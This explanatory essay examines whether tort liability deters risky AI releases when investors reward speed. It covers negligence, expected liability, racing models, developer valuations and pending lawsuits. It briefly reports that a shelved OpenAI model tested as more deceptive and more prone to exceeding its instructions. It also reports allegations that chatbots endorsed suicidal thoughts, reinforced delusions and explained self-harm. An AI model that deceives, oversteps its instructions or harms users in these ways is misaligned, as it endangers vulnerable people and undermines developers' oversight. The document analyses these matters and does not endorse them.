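# Can the Threat of Lawsuits Deter Risky AI Deployment When Investors Reward Speed?

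## How is the threat of a lawsuit supposed to make a company careful?

A company that releases an AI system ahead of its rivals can gain customers, investment and market value. If the system later injures someone, tort law may require the company to pay for the harm. Since the early 1970s, lawyers and economists have studied whether the prospect of such payments makes companies more careful. They developed the theory with examples like car crashes, polluted streams and burst water heaters, long before anyone applied it to AI.

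A tort is an act, or a failure to act, that harms a person or property in a way the law recognises. American tort law is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case, although legislatures now add to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes: to compensate people for injuries, to deter harmful conduct and to punish it. Only deterrence has to work before an injury, while the company is still deciding what to release and when.

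### Kinds of liability, kinds of damages

The dominant rule for accidents is negligence, which is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The person who sues, the plaintiff, must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. A surgeon who operates carelessly on a patient who would have died anyway is not liable for the death, because the carelessness did not cause it. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over lost revenue alone than over injured people or damaged property. To decide what counts as reasonable care, courts look to precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and the customs of the industry, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

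Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not it took reasonable care. Courts apply this rule mainly to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they rarely extend it to new ones.

Product liability covers sellers of defective products. The plaintiff has to show that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a form of strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mixture of strict liability and something close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state. It is unsettled whether product liability covers AI at all. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers,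 and that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss. If a careless defendant does $3,000 of damage to a house, the owner gets $3,000. Compensation can also cover pain and suffering, which is harder to price. If the conduct was egregious, a court may add punitive damages to punish and deter. Statutes and the US Constitution limit both kinds of damages in some cases.

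Few claims reach a verdict. According to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated*, federal trial courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to 30 September 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial. Judges dismiss some of the other cases and plaintiffs drop some, so not all of them settled, and the count excludes state courts. But van der Merwe and colleagues say that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle, and the reason is cost. In *Liability for Accidents*, the Harvard economist Shavell (2005) cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives through the liability system, a dollar or more goes to legal and administrative expenses.

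Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $10 million, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. On average, the trial is worth $3 million to the plaintiff and costs the defendant $5 million, so any settlement between those two figures leaves both sides better off. The settlement amount depends on what each side expects from a trial, even if the trial never happens, so anything that makes a case harder to prove also makes it cheaper to settle. Ramakrishnan raises this point about plaintiffs who must find evidence of what went wrong inside an AI company.

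### Expected liability

What a company should expect to pay for a risk is its expected liability, *L*:

*L* = *p* × *q* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the harm happens, *q* is the chance that the company has to pay if the harm happens, and *D* is the amount it then pays. *q* depends on whether the victim notices the harm, traces it to the company, decides that a suit is worth the trouble, and wins or gets a settlement.

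Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm, and a $2 million precaution would cut that chance to 5%. Suppose also that damages, when the company pays them, equal the harm.

| | Expected liability if *q* = 1 | Total cost to the company if *q* = 1 | Expected liability if *q* = 0.3 | Total cost to the company if *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $5 million | $5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
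| Precaution ($2 million) | $2.5 million | $4.5 million | $0.75 million | $2.75 million |

If the company is certain to pay for any harm it does, the $2 million precaution saves it $2.5 million in expected liability, so it should take the precaution. If it expects to pay only three times in ten, the precaution saves it just $0.75 million, and a company that looks only at its own costs will skip it. The precaution would still avert $2.5 million of expected harm, but victims now bear most of that harm. In this example, the precaution stops paying for itself once *q* falls below 80%.

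One solution is to raise the damages. Shavell shows that if an injurer pays only with probability *q*, damages of *h*/*q*, where *h* is the harm, make expected liability equal the expected harm. With *q* at 0.3, a court would have to award about $167 million for a $50 million harm. Courts usually award punitive damages for a different purpose. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. On that view, a company that dumps toxic waste at night should pay extra, but one that causes harm openly should not, because it already expects to be held liable.

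In the formula, *p* is the company's own estimate, so a company that wrongly thinks its product is safe will feel little deterrence however large the damages. *L* counts only money paid to victims, not the company's legal fees or the damage to its reputation. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several empirical studies in which reputational harm from litigation deterred companies more than the money they lost in court. But the works cited for that finding deal with corporate offenders and criminal fraud, and customers and investors may not react as strongly to an accident.

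### How much care is enough?

The best-known statement of reasonable care as a calculation comes from a shipping case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 the barge Anna C, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had adjusted its ropes. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller pierced its hull, and sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the employee who looked after the barge had left the previous afternoon, and nobody was on board to see the leak.

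Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if it did (*L*, which in Hand's notation is the loss, not expected liability) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Hand offered the algebra tentatively and ruled only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner was itself claiming damages, and Hand used the formula to reduce what it could recover, leaving it to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

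In the example above, *B* is $2 million. It makes sense to compare this with the harm the precaution would avert, which is 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million. The burden is smaller, so a company that skips the precaution is negligent.

Shavell turns the same comparison into a general model. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The total cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and the right amount of care minimizes this sum. That amount still leaves some chance of an accident. If the harm would be $50 million, spending another $3 million to cut its chance from 5% to 4% would avert only $0.5 million of expected harm, so the money would do more good elsewhere.

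Under strict liability, a company pays for both the care it takes and the harm it causes. Its costs are then the same as society's, so it chooses the right amount of care by minimising its own costs. Economists say that liability *internalises* the harm, meaning that the party that creates the risk bears its full expected cost. A negligence rule leads to the same level of care if courts set the standard correctly, because a company is liable for the harm if it spends less than the standard requires and gains nothing by spending more. Shavell credits the proof of both results to Brown, in 1973.

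The two rules have different effects when the company may escape payment. Under negligence, a company that takes the $2 million precaution owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the precaution saves it all of its expected liability, not just half. The precaution then pays for itself whenever *q* is above 40%, compared with 80% under strict liability. That advantage depends on courts charging a careless company for every accident. If courts excused the accidents that the precaution would not have prevented, the threshold would return to 80%, but Shavell thinks they often lack the information to identify those accidents.

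Courts also have to do more under negligence than under strict liability, where they need to measure the harm. In a negligence case, the court must determine how much care the company should have taken and how much it took. The standard leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, to use Shavell's example. When courts make mistakes about care, companies may overspend on it to be sure of meeting the standard.

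Risk depends on how much of an activity a company does as well as how carefully it does it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) was the first paper to separate the two. Strict liability affects both, because even a careful company pays for the accidents that remain, and so pays more the more it does. Negligence mostly doesn't affect the amount of activity, because a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for those accidents, however many times it runs the risk. In the example, each careful release still carries $2.5 million of expected harm, so under negligence ten careful releases would leave strangers to bear $25 million of expected harm.

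### What the result needs

These results describe incentives in a simplified model, and the number of real lawsuits is poor evidence that they hold in practice. About half of American tort litigation concerns car accidents, yet Shavell suspects that the threat of being sued may do little to make people drive safely, since drivers already fear getting hurt. The threat of a suit produces the right amount of care only if several conditions hold at once.

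The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if victims sue, and win when they should. In an example from Shavell, a $1 precaution would cut a certain harm of $100 to a 1% chance, but suing would cost the victim $200. The victim won't sue, so the injurer takes no care and society loses $100. If the victim had been willing to sue, the injurer would have taken the precaution, and the expected cost to everyone would have been $4. Uncertainty about what caused a harm also weakens deterrence. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm, so a company that knows its probability of being the cause will always be under 50% has no reason to reduce the risk.

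For the threat of a lawsuit to make a company take the right amount of care, damages have to equal the harm. They fall short when a statute caps them, or when a court leaves out a loss because it is hard to estimate. Awards for a death tend to be based on lost future earnings, which makes them low for children and the elderly. Damages can also be too high, which under strict liability leads companies to spend too much on care and do too little of a useful activity.

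For the threat to have its full effect, the company has to be able to pay what a court could award. If it cannot, it is *judgment-proof*, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

For the threat of a lawsuit to make a company careful, the people who make its decisions have to feel the cost. Shavell models the firm as maximising profit, as though one person made the choice and later paid the damages. The law partly achieves this by making employers liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, but that liability falls on the company rather than on the manager who approved the release. Final judgment can come years or even decades after a claim, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and by then the manager may have left.

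Lastly, the company's gain has to be society's gain too. Shavell counts the benefits that people and firms get from their activities as benefits to society, and sets the cost of accidents against them. That works when a company earns its profit by making something new, but not when it earns $10 million purely by taking sales from a rival. Such a company would go ahead despite $5 million of expected liability, and society would get $5 million of expected harm and nothing in return. Full liability may also stop a release that was worth having, if outsiders benefit from the product without paying for it. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence to strict liability for AI.

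These conditions are especially hard to meet for two kinds of harm, catastrophic and diffuse. Catastrophic harm is so large that the company responsible could not pay for it, so *D* is smaller than the harm. A company worth $10 billion that does $100 billion of harm has at most $10 billion to lose. Diffuse harm is spread over so many people, or is so hard to trace, that few victims can sue, which makes *q* low. Pollution that costs each of ten million people $20 does $200 million of harm, but no victim would hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action, in which one suit covers many victims, can help. Shavell doubts it is enough for industrial pollution that continuously affects millions of people, because measuring each victim's damages would probably cost more than controlling the pollution some other way.

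## How does a valuation that rewards speed change the calculation?

When a company has an AI system almost ready, being careful often means delaying its release, for example to test for another month while rivals release their own systems. By waiting, the company gives up the *value of speed*, the market value it would gain by releasing the system now instead of later. A company that considers only its own costs will wait if the delay cuts its expected liability by more than the value of speed.

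### When waiting is best but liability can't bring it about

Suppose a month's delay would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 10% to 5%. Society's expected loss would fall by $0.5 billion. If the company would have a 30% chance of having to pay for the harm (*q* = 0.3), its own expected loss would fall by only $0.15 billion. Releasing a month earlier is worth $1 billion to the company, so it releases now. It would do the same if it were certain to have to pay for any harm, because $0.5 billion is still less than $1 billion.

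That may be the right decision. If the whole $1 billion is new value, from work that customers could not have done without the system, waiting costs society $1 billion and saves it $0.5 billion. But suppose only $0.2 billion is new, and the other $0.8 billion comes from customers who would have bought something similar from a rival. The rivals lose that $0.8 billion, so society is no richer for it. Waiting would then cost society $0.2 billion and still save it $0.5 billion. The company's figures are the same in both cases, so it releases the system either way.

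| Whose costs and gains | Gain from waiting a month | Cost of waiting a month | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, *q* = 0.3 | $0.15 billion | $1 billion | Release |
| Company, *q* = 1 | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Release |
| Society, if all $1 billion is new value | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Release |
| Society, if $0.2 billion is new value | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion | Wait |

Ordinary under-deterrence is a different problem. If the month were worth $0.3 billion to the company, all of it new value, society would want the company to wait. The company would release with *q* at 0.3 but wait with *q* at 1. Making payment more likely would therefore help, and so would Shavell's proposal to raise damages to *h*/*q*, which is about $33 billion here.

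The same remedy fails when the company is taking sales from rivals, because it raises expected liability only to the level of the expected harm, which is less than the company's $1 billion gain. To make the company wait, a court would have to award more than $20 billion for a $10 billion harm if payment were certain, and more than $67 billion if *q* were 0.3. The court would be adding damages because of sales that competitors lost, which have nothing to do with the victim's injury.

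The example leaves out what customers gain from earlier access beyond what they pay for it. If that gain were more than $0.3 billion, an early release would be good for society after all. The gain is hard to estimate for a real product, and a court would not normally try.

These figures assume strict liability. If courts applied negligence and treated the early release as careless, waiting would save the company twice as much, $0.3 billion with *q* at 0.3 and $1 billion with *q* at 1, which only just matches the value of speed. But a court might decide that the early release was reasonable. Hand's formula compares the burden of waiting with the $0.5 billion of expected harm that waiting would avert, so the result depends on whose burden the court counts. The release was reasonable if the court counts the $1 billion the company would lose by waiting, but negligent if it counts the $0.2 billion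 society would lose.

### Why fear of a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a company in a race may go ahead with a release that could ruin everyone, itself included. The danger to itself may therefore not be enough to hold a company back without the threat of a lawsuit. Tan models two rivals competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the cognitive work people do. The paper mainly concerns the United States and China, but Tan applies the result to any race in which the winner takes most of the prize and a disaster would hit everyone.

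Let *V* be the value of the system and π the chance that it turns out to be safe. The rival that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I* to do so. The follower gets a share *S* of the value. If the system is unsafe, each of them suffers a loss *C* (Tan's symbol for it is *D*). They can expect:

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*C* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*C*

The follower suffers the catastrophe although it deployed nothing. To decide whether to go first, each rival subtracts the follower's payoff from the leader's:

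Leader − Follower = (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*

The loss *C* is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Each rival goes first if this difference is positive, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose *V* is $50 billion, π is 90%, *I* is $10 billion and *C* is $1 trillion, and the winner takes everything, so *S* is zero. The leader expects to gain $45 billion but lose $100 billion from catastrophe and $10 billion in cost, for a net loss of $65 billion. The follower expects to lose $100 billion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but going first still beats going second by $35 billion. If *C* is $10 trillion, the leader expects to lose $965 billion and the follower $1,000 billion, so the difference is still $35 billion.

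Tan calls the range of values in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from about $11 billion, where leading starts to beat following, to about $122 billion, where deployment would pay for itself without a race. A planner who counted both rivals' losses would wait until the system was worth about $233 billion. A larger *C* raises the last two figures but not the first, so the region gets wider.

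Rivals race even faster if each believes its own system is the safer one. If a company gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 80%, going first looks $135 billion better than following, instead of $35 billion, because it seems to spare the world an extra 10% chance of losing $1 trillion. The company counts that loss twice only if it also cares about the rival's share.

The result depends on the assumption that if one company waits, its rival deploys at once and with the same chance of catastrophe, and without that assumption *C* matters again. In the example, a company that goes first expects to lose $65 billion. If it waits and its rival has only a 50% chance of deploying, it expects to lose $50 billion, so it should wait. It should go first only if it thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to deploy. With *C* at $10 trillion, that threshold rises to 96.5%, so a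 worse catastrophe makes a company more cautious unless it is nearly sure its rival will deploy. Tan partly agrees, accepting that a leader that can verify its rival is far behind goes back to weighing its own costs and benefits. Tan also discusses a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. That paper models the choice before the race begins, and Tan replies that once a race is under way, each side assumes the other will accelerate.

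Unlike *C*, damages fall only on the company that deployed. In the example, the leader has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so each $10 billion it would then have to pay reduces the advantage of going first by $1 billion. If the leader were certain to have to pay after a catastrophe, damages of $350 billion would remove the advantage. To make it wait as long as the planner would, damages would have to be twice *C*, or $2 trillion. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much, but argues that smaller amounts, posted before deployment, would still narrow the suicide region.

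Most harms from AI are not shared in this way. When a system injures a user, neither the developer nor its rival suffers the injury, so the developer takes it into account only because of liability, reputation or conscience.

### What are the companies worth?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money (Anthropic, 2026), up from $380 billion in February (Quartz, 2026). In November it sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) puts the valuation at about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

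Some of the increase is cash from investors. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the offering and $26.0 billion from a sale of shares to seven technology companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Without that $117.6 billion, the company was worth about $1.38 trillion, roughly $0.4 trillion more than in May.

The share count matters just as much. The shares closed at about $97 on the first day of trading. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which gives $1.75 trillion, both use that closing price. The lower valuation implies about 13 billion shares and the higher one about 18 billion. The $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 also implies about 18 billion shares, so it should be compared with $1.75 trillion. Comparing it with $1.3 trillion would wrongly suggest that the company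 lost value on a day when its shares rose 17%.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Investors therefore value each of two direct rivals at more than $1 trillion. They may expect the companies to share the value, which would weaken the incentive to race in Tan's model. If the follower got 40% of the value in the example above, going first would no longer be worthwhile. But the valuations would be much the same if investors thought each company had an even chance of capturing all the value.

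The value of speed is the difference between what a company is worth if it releases now and what it would have been worth if it had released later. Only one of the two ever happens, and a rise in valuation doesn't measure the difference. Anthropic's valuation, for example, could rise because its revenue grew, its prospects improved or investors became keener on AI in general. Valuations do give a sense of scale. The $1 billion month in the worked example is less than 0.07% of $1.5 trillion. If a month's delay cost a company of that size 1% of its value, the value of speed would be $15 billion.

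### What does a delay cost?

Share prices offer a better way to estimate the value of speed. Economists take the change in a company's share price when unexpected news arrives, subtract the change they would expect from the market's overall movement, and multiply the remainder by the company's value. A surprise delay would be ideal news to study, but OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and Anthropic's began trading only on 19 November 2026. Even for a listed company, a small effect would be hard to detect. ABC News reports that Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion when trading opened and about $1.75 trillion at the close, a drop of about $260 billion that would obscure a $1 billion effect.

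Some indirect evidence comes from the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026), who says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% on news that its revenue growth had slowed to 45% in the third quarter. On a company worth $1 trillion, 4% is $40 billion. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown to a period in which Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and thinks the fall would have been larger if traders hadn't already known about it. So falling behind for a few months may cost tens of billions of dollars. But Mowshowitz also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and claims that demand is seasonal, and the traders were reacting to revenue, not to a release date.

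How much a month matters also depends on whether customers stay. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) says that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months, while switching costs last much longer. It puts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at 54% of enterprise coding, and says the tool is so deeply built into customers' systems that a better rival model would not dislodge it. If that is right, a company that releases a month late loses little from having the second-best model for a while, but customers who choose a rival that month may stay with it for years. Where the rival's product is nearly as good, most of the company's loss is the rival's gain, so this part of the value of speed benefits society least.

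OpenAI gave up some speed in September 2026. On the 28th, it confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

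Jackson gives OpenAI credit for what looked like a unilateral decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The decision shows that a company in a close race will sometimes wait, though OpenAI may have given up less than it seems. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had something new. A company whose best model was a year old would have had more to lose by waiting.

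It is also hard to tell what part liability played. OpenAI said it waited for safety reasons, but a company thinking only about lawsuits would also have had more reason to wait. Once a company's own tests have found that a model deceives people and exceeds its instructions, anyone harmed by that behaviour has much better evidence of carelessness, so the test results would raise *q* for that release.

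We can't tell from OpenAI's November valuation how much the delay cost. In *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, Ehsan (2026) reports that the company first sought $1.4 trillion, $150 billion more than it got, and attributes the difference to a gap between OpenAI's growth story and investors' appetite. Investors were also nervous about the market in general that month. In *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, Krudy (2026) describes several volatile weeks in which investors asked whether valuations had risen too far and too fast.

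### Who gains now, and who pays later?

A company benefits from speed immediately but pays damages years later, if at all. If it discounts future payments at 10% a year, damages due in five years are worth 62% of their amount today. In the worked example, a month's delay would cut expected liability by $0.15 billion, but discounting reduces that saving to about $0.09 billion unless the court adds interest to make up for the wait.

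Executives may plan over a shorter period than the company does. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the shares. An early release worth $1 billion to the company is worth $1 million to the executive, and the executive's portion of the extra expected liability is $150,000. If the executive sells the shares before anyone else learns of the risk, the buyers bear the liability and the executive keeps the $1 million. Paying executives in shares they must hold for many years would weaken this incentive, as would letting the company take back bonuses after a judgment.

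The argument depends on buyers not knowing about the risk. Investors who foresaw the liability would immediately pay less for the shares, and the executive would lose money on the sale. But a company may keep its safety test results to itself. In Anthropic's offering, existing shareholders sold about 23.6 million shares for almost $2 billion, according to Anthropic. They would normally keep that money even if a court later ruled against the company.

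Anthropic's structure is meant to reduce the share price's influence on its decisions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, describes it as a public benefit corporation. It must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot vote them out for being slow.

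That protects the people in charge from impatient shareholders, but not from competitors. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that its business will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. He adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Founders who never intend to sell a share may still release early if they believe that coming second would be worse for the company or the world.

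### Does a high valuation also make a company careful?

The worked example left out what an accident would do to the company's own value. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats misbehaving AI agents as a real investment risk because they could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployments and a loss of customers' trust. If an accident would cut the company's $1.5 trillion value by $17 billion, a month's delay that made the accident 5 percentage points less likely would save an expected $0.85 billion. Adding the $0.15 billion of expected liability brings the benefit of waiting to $1 billion, the same as the value of speed. So the company would wait if it expected an accident to reduce its value by more than about 1.1%, even if the law never changed.

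This is a serious objection to the idea that high valuations make companies reckless, and it might explain the Astra decision better than the threat of lawsuits does. But the value of speed can grow with the valuation too. If the month is worth 1% of the company, or $15 billion, the accident would have to destroy about 20% of the company's value for waiting to be worthwhile. If the month is worth more than 5%, waiting would not be worthwhile even if the accident would destroy the whole company. Damages for a $10 billion harm are the same whether the company is worth $50 billion or $1.5 trillion, so liability for a harm of a given size becomes a smaller part of the decision as valuations rise.

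The loss of value also has to fall on the company that caused the accident. If governments respond by restricting every developer, or customers lose faith in AI, rivals lose value too. A company that expects a rival to cause the same accident anyway will give that shared loss little weight, for the same reason that *C* drops out of Tan's model.

A high valuation makes large judgments easier to pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand before the offering at $131 billion, and the company then received another $117.6 billion. It could pay for a $10 billion harm many times over. The $1.5 billion it agreed to pay in a copyright settlement is about 1% of what it held before the offering. Inability to pay therefore doesn't weaken deterrence for harms of this size.

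The valuation gives less assurance that a company could pay for harms in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so much of its cash may be gone by the time a court rules. A company can raise more by selling new shares, but investors would probably pay much less for them after the accident.

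## What have AI companies paid so far, and what claims do they face?

As far as the public record shows, AI developers have paid much more for copying books than for injuring people. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, settled five suits over harm to young people without disclosing the amount. OpenAI faces the largest group of pending claims. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have returned a verdict in a chatbot injury case.

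| Claim | Date | Amount paid or sought | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors against Anthropic, over pirated books | Agreed August 2025 | $1.5 billion | Court approved it in July 2026; appeals followed |
| Families against Character.AI and Google, five suits | Agreed January 2026 | Undisclosed | Settled in principle |
| ChatGPT users and families against OpenAI | Twelve suits coordinated February 2026, more since | No award yet | Pending |
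| Florida against OpenAI and its chief executive | June 2026 | Up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages | Pending |
| Tumbler Ridge victims, witnesses and British Columbia against OpenAI | 37 claims by September 2026, then the province | No award yet | Pending |
| Eight states against OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | No award yet | Pending |
| California against OpenAI, over the Hugging Face attack | 16 November 2026 | Civil penalties and profits | Pending |

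### Anthropic and the pirated books

According to AI Law Wiki, authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson alleged that Anthropic trained Claude on pirated copies from LibGen and PiLiMi, two "shadow libraries" that offer books without permission. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought, but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could therefore still be liable for how it got the books. In the settlement, it stated that it had not used either library to train any model it released commercially.

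US copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages, a set sum for each work, instead of proving what the copying cost. The sum ranges from $200 to $150,000, and the usual minimum is $750, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic's settlement covers 482,460 works. It would have owed about $362 million at $750 each, and about $72 billion at $150,000 each.

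Anthropic settled for about $3,000 a work, before legal fees and costs. Some authors objected that this was too little. The court answered that they might have lost at trial, and that Anthropic had already asked an appeals court to review the decision letting them sue as a class. A win might also have been overturned, because other courts have doubted whether a large class can constitutionally collect billions in statutory damages. The $1.5 billion settlement is about 2% of the maximum statutory damages, so if Anthropic saw even a 3% chance of having to pay the maximum, settling was cheaper on average than going to trial.

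Anthropic also has to destroy its pirated copies of the works. It doesn't have to delete any model, pay for licences or credit authors in Claude's answers, though objectors had asked for all three. The authors gave up only their claims over past copying. They can still sue over Claude's output, and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

AI Law Wiki lists four payments, the last being $450 million due in September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed the court's approval.

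Even if Anthropic had foreseen its $1.5 billion settlement, it might still have downloaded the books instead of buying them. The shadow libraries held millions of books. Suppose Anthropic would have had to buy five million at $30 each, for $150 million. Buying would have had the lower expected cost if Anthropic put the chance of having to pay the settlement above 10%. But downloading is faster than buying and scanning. Even if Anthropic had been certain to pay, downloading would have made more financial sense if the time saved was worth more than $1.35 billion. That is less than 0.4% of the $380 billion at which investors valued the company in February 2026, six months after it settled.

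The authors also had advantages that most injured people lack. Few of them would have sued alone over $3,000, but copyright registrations made it possible to list the works, and the statute had already set a range of damages. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91% of the works. Their lawyers asked for $187.5 million, 12.5% of the fund. The court thought this would be a windfall, since it was nearly seven times the value of their hours, and decided to base the fee on the hours instead. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar in legal and administrative expenses for every dollar of compensation. Even the full fee request would have been far below that, although it doesn't include Anthropic's own legal costs.

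Because Anthropic settled, the case set no precedent for other developers, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Similar suits continue, including claims by two publishers and a group of authors against the companies behind the Grok model (Law360, *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*).

### Deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

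The first injury cases to settle were against Character.AI. Families alleged that its chatbots encouraged children to harm themselves, sent sexually explicit messages and did not discourage suicide, according to Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Google had paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology, and the families argued that Google had played a substantial part in developing the chatbots, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*.

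Duffy reported for CNN that the settlement covers a case brought by Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The claims included negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings.

Because the amount is secret, other developers can't use it to estimate what a similar claim would cost them, but some plaintiffs' lawyers can. For example, the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Garcia, is now helping to sue OpenAI over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

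That case is one of a growing number over ChatGPT. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In one of the five, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, 23, after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025).

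Lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several plaintiffs, says two of these clients developed psychosis after months of conversations with ChatGPT and are now recovering. It expects the new cases to join the coordinated ones.

Two further suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. One alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one suit merely because the other was under way in state court (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The ruling leaves open whether the family will win.

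### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police, and she had opened another. Seven families of victims sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that thirty more plaintiffs, including teachers and students from the school she attacked, sued in September. The government of British Columbia is now suing too.

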